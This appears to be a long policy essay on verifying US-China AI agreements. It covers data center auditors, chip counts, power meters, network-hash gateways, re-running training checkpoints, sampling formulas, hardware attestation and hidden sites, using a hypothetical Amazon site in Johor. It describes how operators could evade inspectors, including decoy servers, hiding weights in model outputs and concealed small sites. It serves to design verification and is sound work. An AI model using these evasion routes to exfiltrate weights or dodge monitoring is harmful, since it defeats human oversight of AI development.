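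Analysts had expected less access. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* pointed out that Chinese officials would hand over the documents and sit in on interviews, and might manage to keep sensitive state companies out of the inspections. The first inspection reports, in May 2023, suggest that the access was real, because inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they were leaving the New York Stock Exchange. China may have granted access only after deciding which companies would no longer be subject to inspection.

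### An office outside American control

An auditor with all this access would still be of little use to China if an American judge could order it to keep quiet. Its headquarters, its records and the people who sign its findings would need to be outside US jurisdiction. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China instead requires testing laboratories to have their headquarters in the United States.

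Being outside the United States would not be enough to protect an auditor's work from American trade restrictions. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary, including the Banbury center, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing reduced the center's productivity, even though it was doing security work for the government of Britain, an American ally. In November 2020 Huawei moved the center into a new company that was not on the list. By then Britain had advised phone companies to stop buying some Huawei products, partly because new American chip rules would make it harder for the center to vouch for them.

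An auditor in Geneva would be vulnerable in the same way if it kept its files on Azure or needed American software to read the logs. The US government has also sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, so working for an international body might not protect an auditor's staff.

When the US government itself needed a monitor, it preferred an American company. It turned down Oracle as an inspector while ByteDance controlled TikTok. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's US business to investors led by Oracle and Silver Lake, a private equity firm, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). Oracle now owns 15 percent of the business, stores its data and audits its compliance with the security terms.

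By the standards of the Gujarat experiment, this is a terrible design because the auditor profits when the company does. The US government seems content with it, presumably because Oracle and the new owners are subject to American law. In August the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quoted experts who concluded that ownership and geopolitics had largely driven the earlier restrictions. They have a point, and Beijing behaves similarly in requiring Chinese companies to operate Azure in China. No national auditor will satisfy both governments if each trusts only an auditor it can command.

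### Telling every government at once

GCC High's assessors privately warned FedRAMP about the product but recommended it in their official assessments. An agency that relied on those assessments would not have known about the assessors' doubts. An auditor that briefed one government before the others would similarly leave the others uninformed, and would give the first government time to press for changes.

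One remedy is to send every government the same signed finding on a fixed date each month. Nobody could then alter just one government's copy, and a missing finding would be obvious. In the neutral state's example, the months with silenced findings would have no signed finding, and a signed clean finding would again leave a risk of only 1.1 percent. This works only if nobody can force the auditor to sign a false finding, which is another reason to keep the auditor outside the jurisdiction of American and Chinese courts.

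Reporting a finding to everyone at once can harm the company if the auditor has made a mistake. Amazon, for example, would not want Beijing to read that 800 chips were missing if they were in a repair shop. The auditor could give the company 72 hours to respond and then send out the company's response with the finding, as long as the company could not delay publication. If the auditor thought a prohibited training run was under way, it could report the finding without waiting.

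### A price for refusing

China opened its audit firms to inspection under the threat that its companies would be removed from American exchanges. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the United States could ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 companies based in China faced removal, according to the National Law Review. The chair of the PCAOB called access to American capital markets "a privilege, not a right" when the protocol was signed.

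FedRAMP had a similar power over Microsoft but found it could not use it. Agencies were allowed to adopt Microsoft's GCC High cloud during the review, and by the time the reviewers gave up in October 2023, the Justice Department and much of the defense industry depended on it. Microsoft and the Justice Department pushed back. A new team started again in 2024, managed to examine only two of the many services, and also lacked confidence in the product's security.

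FedRAMP authorized the Microsoft service anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it. It attached a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft maintains that it provided comprehensive documentation throughout.

A host state should settle the terms of access before a data center opens. Malaysia could make inspections a condition of the building permit or the electricity connection. Once local banks and hospitals relied on Amazon's machines in Johor, closing the data center would hurt Malaysia too.

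A refusal can also be evidence. Suppose nine in ten honest companies would let the auditor in, but only three in ten companies with something to hide would. If the chance of a violation is 20 percent to begin with, a refusal raises it to:

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64 percent

If the US government forbade all American companies to admit the auditor, the neutral state would learn nothing about a particular company from its refusal and would keep its estimate at 20 percent.

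Even if a refusal to admit inspectors raises suspicion, it may not lead to a remedy. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA visit two sites where inspectors suspected it of hiding nuclear waste. The agency reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Trade secrets, spies and American refusal

Cloud companies would object that an auditor could learn their customers' secrets. Most of what the auditor needs is fairly routine, such as names, chip counts and power readings, and it would rarely have to open a customer's files. But competitors would know that a new model was coming if they saw a log showing that one developer had just put 50,000 chips on a single job.

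The Banbury center is a useful precedent because its staff examined Huawei's source code, which is more sensitive than a usage log. Huawei's own security teams had to approve the building first. A data center auditor could likewise read the logs on site and take away only totals and evidence of violations. The auditor would need to take that evidence because a government accused of breaking a treaty would demand proof.

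The fear of spying is reasonable too. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN commission disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. That year the UN replaced the commission with one that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. China would have good reason to bring this up, and Washington would worry about a Chinese inspector near servers that hold an American developer's model.

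Under nuclear safeguards, a country can reject individual inspectors and have officials accompany the rest. If it keeps rejecting them, the IAEA's director can take the matter to the agency's governing board. The same rules would make it harder for inspectors to steal from a data center, although an escort could also steer them away from rooms the host wants to hide.

An American refusal would be much harder to get around. In September 2026 President Trump had technology executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). That doesn't suggest much interest in admitting foreign inspectors. The United States has accepted them before, but with exceptions. Since 1980 it has let the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear plants unless they have direct national security significance. The US law that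 carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

A similar exception for AI might be tolerable if it were small. Together, the chips that Microsoft has licenses to bring to the Emirates would take about 113 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the Pentagon could exempt a tenth of them from inspection, the exempt chips would take about 1,130 days, but if it could exempt half, they would take only about 226. The auditor would therefore have to be able to check the size of the exempt area from outside.

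American companies might be less opposed than their government. An honest company gains from an auditor, because its clean reports become believable.

A host state could also go ahead without Washington's consent. A Malaysian inspector with legal authority could enter Amazon's building in Johor, count the chips and question the manager, and an American secrecy order would not bind the inspector. But the order might still bind Amazon's staff, and some records might be in Seattle. Washington could respond by making it harder to send chips to Malaysia, so a small host state would want others to adopt the same rule at the same time.

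### Who could do the job

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not propose inspecting data centers, but auditors probably could not verify much about AI training without doing so.

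The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Guterres said gives all countries the same evidence to work from. It assesses research and has no inspectors or right to enter a building. It could help write the auditor's methods. The IAEA has inspectors and decades of experience, but its statute covers atomic energy, and its members would have to agree to a very different task.

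The big accounting firms could start soonest. Ernst & Young's work in Banbury shows that such a firm can monitor an inspector's independence inside a company at the center of a dispute between two governments. But Ernst & Young also audits Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, and Deloitte audits Microsoft. Both have large American businesses that Washington could pressure. These firms would be more useful for checking the independent auditor's own books and procedures than for signing its findings.

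A neutral country could host the auditor, but neutrality would not guarantee independence. Crypto AG's customers trusted it as a Swiss company while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. The choice of staff would matter more than the location, and some of them should be people who would be glad to find a violation.

Argentina and Brazil both once pursued secret nuclear programs. Since 1991, they have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, and the IAEA checks both countries as well. Under a similar arrangement, Chinese inspectors could examine Amazon's data center in Johor and American inspectors could examine Alibaba's data centers elsewhere in Malaysia, with staff from third countries in charge of both teams. If the Chinese inspectors found nothing wrong at Amazon, Beijing would struggle to dismiss the result as American propaganda.

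The comparison makes a new agency look easier to create than it would be, because Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier and had largely decided they did not want the bomb, whereas the United States and China are still racing to build more capable AI. A new agency would also take time. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but its inspectors could not begin work until it came into force in April 1997. Malaysia could send its own inspectors into Johor much sooner, since it would only have to change its own law.

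## Technical evidence that does not rest on the company's word

A Malaysian inspector with the right to enter Amazon's data center in Johor would still depend on Amazon's records to learn what the chips had been doing. Some researchers therefore want checks that would expose a false report even if the operator, its suppliers and its government were all lying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) plans for a case in which a government has organized chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and customers to work together against the verifier. China would assume something close to this about an American data center.

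Like nuclear inspection, this approach starts from declarations, here a list of every large job the chips ran. The verifier then has to confirm that those jobs ran as described, that they broke no rule, that the chips had no time left for other large jobs, and that nobody has an undeclared large data center. A cheater will look for whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so excellent checks in Johor achieve little if a developer can easily hide a second site elsewhere.

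### Counting chips and metering power

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that could be working within about a year. They wrote for BIS, but another government could use many of the same methods on its own territory. To count chips, inspectors first get a list of serial numbers and a rack plan from the operator. They then visit the data center, open a random sample of servers and check the serial numbers against the list.

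Inspectors can be deceived even when they count servers in person. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included filling a facility with non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already been removed. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should check who is showing them around and test that the machines work.

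Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking a few chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them in. This should cause little disruption, because data centers already swap out faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. Avellar and Grunewald would have owners send the chips to an American embassy or consulate, but Malaysia could name a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur instead.

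A chip count shows how much computing a site could do, and electricity meters help show how much it did. The easiest thing to confirm with a meter is that chips are switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a proposed US-China agreement, would use this as a fallback. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to power them down, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The proposal treats power use, heat and network traffic measured from outside a working data center only as clues.

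For chips that are running, Baker and colleagues would compare the meter readings with the declared jobs. Suppose the 12,000 H100s in Johor ran for 30 days, or 8.64 million chip-hours, and Amazon declared one job of 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier assumes that a well-run job reaches 50 percent of peak speed, the job should have taken:

10²⁵ ÷ (989 trillion × 3,600 × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

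That leaves about 3 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for a hidden job of 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. But an honest customer whose chips reached only a third of peak speed would leave the same surplus, and real jobs use from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest customers reach the assumed speed, and also checking whether the chips' power use rises and falls as expected for the declared job.

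A few standard meters can measure a whole building's electricity use. A verifier might need a sensor on every chip to get a precise figure, which would mean making and installing millions of them worldwide. An operator could also tamper with a meter or run a cable around it, so inspectors would need sealed equipment and would have to look for hidden cables and generators.

Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods depend partly on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner, who supplies many of the documents. They still think the methods are worth using together because each one makes cheating more expensive.

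### Recording what goes in and out

A customer who secretly trains a model usually needs to get it out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves over the network, in a form that the verifier can check later without reading it. Their method works as follows:

1. The operator routes every cable between the chips and the outside world through a gateway device.
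2. The device computes a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes, and nobody can work backward from it to the data.
3. The verifier receives and stores the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the original data to a secure facility, along with the inputs that produced it.
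5. The facility runs the job again, hashes the result and tells the verifier whether the two hashes match.

If enough hashes match, the verifier can be fairly confident that the chips were busy with the declared jobs. An operator that had sent out a secretly trained model would have network traffic it could not explain.

Splitters divide the light in the fiber-optic cables so that each side gets a copy of the signals it needs to check, and neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. The operator can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check whether the operator has altered them. This would be a great advantage between the United States and China, since each would suspect a sealed box made by the other.

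The operator might try to hide messages in ordinary traffic, for instance by varying when data packets leave. To prevent this, the gateway would send packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite unused or freely chosen fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate.

It is harder to stop someone from hiding data in a model's answers. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question because of rounding in the hardware, so the facility has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word fragment that a model writes at each step. With 200,000 chips writing 2,000 tokens a second each, that would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, 12,000 chips in Johor would need about 39 days:

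12,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2.4 million bits per second

8 trillion bits ÷ 2.4 million ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 39 days

The best remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software meant to do this at full scale with little loss of speed.

The cost looks modest. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They estimate that the operator of a data center with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, this storage would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of what such a data center costs. The real figure could be far lower, because they deliberately assumed very wasteful storage. But they have not yet tested the complete system, and these figures exclude the facility that would repeat the jobs.

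The method also assumes that data can leave only through the cables. An employee could carry a trained model out of the building on a few drives, so somebody has to search people and equipment at the door. The gateway would not catch a secret experiment whose only valuable result was a short answer, such as whether a new training method worked. A secretly trained model could stay inside and answer users' questions over the monitored cables. That would be riskier for the operator, because its answers would probably not match those produced when the facility ran the declared model.

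Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for an operator that serves its own model to customers. Amazon rents chips to many customers, who may encrypt their traffic before it reaches the gateway. The gateway could hash the encrypted data, but someone would have to supply the keys later. In Johor that would often be the customer, so Malaysia would need rules that bind Amazon's customers as well as Amazon.

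### Re-running jobs in a trusted data center

Developers regularly save snapshots of a large model, called checkpoints, during the weeks or months it takes to train. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator declare these checkpoints, along with the code and the training data. The verifier would choose two neighboring checkpoints at random and rerun the training from the earlier one to see if it led to the later one. To check a finished model, the verifier would regenerate a random sample of its answers.

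A match would not prove the operator's account true, because the operator might have fabricated the whole record. For example, the declared "training" program might just load numbers prepared in advance. To make fabrication harder, the verifier could require a random starting point and a random order for the training data. It could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data best, as a real one would. Researchers have run only limited tests of these defenses. A fixed random order also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data as it goes.

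To repeat the training, the verifier needs the model's weights, which are a developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a "trusted cluster", a small data center that each side secures against the other. The verifier would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results. The developer's side would control the rooms that housed them and inspect everything that left, so that little more than a verdict got out.

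Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a shared facility "a tall order". They suggest it might have to be a new building in a neutral country and could take years of collaboration. Even in Switzerland, it would need chips similar to the operator's, and the US government could refuse to license them. American developers would also need permission to send their models there.

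### How many jobs to check

The verifier does not have to repeat everything. Suppose the operator declares *N* segments of computing and has falsified *d* of them. If the verifier checks *n* segments at random, each false one has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is then approximately:

(1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ

If *b* is the highest chance of missing them all that the verifier will accept, the number of checks it needs is:

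*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

Nuclear inspectors use the same formula to decide how many items to measure. The table gives the results for 10,000 segments and a 5 percent chance of missing every false one.

| Falsified segments | Share of all segments | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 667 | 6.7% | 45 |
| 100 | 1% | 295 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

The top row represents a secret job on 800 of the 12,000 chips in Johor, which the verifier would probably catch with 45 checks. With 295 checks, the verifier would repeat about 3 percent of the computing, so a trusted cluster of about 350 H100s could keep up with the whole site. To catch ten false segments, it would need about 3,100 checks.

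A larger data center does not require many more checks if the share of traffic misreported stays the same. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of traffic were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting the misreporting, however much traffic there was.

Random checks work badly when the lie is confined to one place. An operator might join parts of two different training runs and present them as one, and the only false step would be at the join. If the run were divided into 10,000 segments, the verifier would have to check 9,500 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues would instead run a quick test that takes little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

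The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If checks detected only half of them, the verifier would need 590 checks instead of 295. The operator must also be unable to rewrite its records after learning which segments the verifier has picked. The hashes from the gateway device would help prevent this, because the verifier would already have them.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these checks with others in a six-layer scheme. Each layer is a set of methods that could verify an agreement by itself if it worked perfectly.

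| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the jobs they run | The verifier may not trust whoever made the chips |
| Network taps | Devices log samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | The verifier compares readings with declared jobs and re-runs a sample | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
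| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in private | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | The verifier questions employees | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other's programs | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If three layers each missed 30 percent of violations and their failures were unrelated, only 2.7 percent of violations would escape all three. In practice, some failures would be related. For example, a government could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower program by entrusting a secret training run to a few carefully chosen engineers.

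The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, which means many people might notice something wrong. But Baker and colleagues expect these numbers to fall as AI does more of the engineering. They think an operator could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

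The paper gives no total cost or completion date for the scheme. If the security features in four million AI chips turned out to be flawed, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper cites this cost as a reason to favor separate devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips. Very little money was going into the research. The paper reports $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of such devices, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for security mechanisms built into AI hardware.

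Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods would need years of research, though engineers could probably design and test one version of an add-on security processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing inspectors more access.

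*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that inspections are labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites a proposed top level of assurance for AI audits, which would combine short-notice inspections with hardware attestation and taking sample chips apart. The researchers who proposed that level considered it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

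### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation looks like a way to avoid much of this work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip measures the software it is running, combines the measurement with the random number and signs the result with its key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's published records. The random number shows that the reply is new.

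A verifier in Beijing could learn from the reply, without visiting Johor, that a genuine H100 was running a particular version of some software. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious scheme in which chips would sign a certificate for every job, recording the code and data used to produce each model.

But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and the companies that vouch for the keys in advanced AI chips are mostly American. The manufacturer also usually decides which basic software a chip will accept as genuine. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not kept copies of the keys or approved a special version of the software for the US government. So it would be relying on Nvidia's word instead of Amazon's, and Nvidia is subject to the same American laws. Washington would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei, which has announced its own security features.

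It may be possible to transfer the power to approve software from the manufacturer to the verifier. Baker and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers disclose their chip designs and that inspectors take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, to check whether they match the designs. They acknowledge that this would be slow and expensive.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also defeated some protections of this kind. An operator has that access to its own chips every day, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made.

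Even a perfect signature would cover only the chips that replied. Onni Aarne and James Petrie make the related point in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a data center can support the claim that no significant forbidden job ran there only if it has verifiable records of nearly all its significant jobs. If 800 of the 12,000 chips in Johor never replied, the verifier would know nothing about what they had done. Unless somebody had counted the chips, it would not even know that any were missing.

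Hardware attestation can also help show where a chip is. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version that uses its own servers. If Malaysia ran the servers, it could rely on its own measurements but would still have to trust Nvidia's keys.

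Location verification worried China's internet regulator in the H20 case, and some American lawmakers still want to require it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of it on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

### Undeclared sites

Every method of monitoring a data center assumes the verifier knows where it is. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a hidden site would have to be for outsiders to probably miss it. The table shows their findings and the amount of computing each site could do in 293 days with H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

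| H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Operations in 293 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-meter container | 10²⁴ |

One program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This was a single test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone tried to hide data centers, a verifier could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

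Sales records help limit the problem. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI computing, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's limit on training. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a violator using H100s would need either a site big enough for satellites to have a good chance of spotting it, or nearly eight years at a site with 1,000 chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which a container of 100 chips could reach in under ten months. Such a strict limit would make hidden sites the hardest part of the agreement to police.

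Good checks at declared sites cannot make up for this. Suppose the neutral state again starts with a 20 percent chance of a violation, and that inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites. If half of all violators used a hidden site and nobody ever found it, the inspectors would miss 52.5 percent of violations overall. After a clean result, the chance of a violation would be:

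0.2 × 0.525 ÷ (0.2 × 0.525 + 0.8) ≈ 11.6 percent

If there were no hidden sites, it would be about 1.2 percent.

### What a host state could start alone

Malaysia could start by comparing the serial numbers of the chips in Johor with its import permits and customs records. It could order the local power company to hand over its electricity readings, then use them to check Amazon's declarations and look for large, steady loads at undeclared sites. Officials could also inspect new data centers during construction to make sure there were no hidden rooms. If Malaysia protected whistleblowers, local staff could tell the government about anything the inspectors had missed, though someone with an American security clearance would still risk prosecution in the United States.

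Malaysia could also make a gateway device a condition of operating a data center. It could start collecting hashes without a trusted cluster, provided that Amazon and its customers kept the matching data. It could then check old records once somebody had built a facility for re-running jobs. Until then, it would have no proof that the declared jobs were real. Amazon might also refuse on its customers' behalf.

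Re-running American developers' jobs would still require US consent, and classified jobs would remain undeclared. The technical papers do not solve this problem, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work.

The simplest checks would give Malaysia useful information without relying on what Amazon said about its customers. If Malaysian inspectors counted 12,000 H100s at an Amazon site in Johor, they could calculate that the site would need at least 49 days to do 10²⁶ operations, even with every chip running at full speed on 8-bit numbers. But they could not tell whether a developer using those chips was also using another 12,000 in Singapore.
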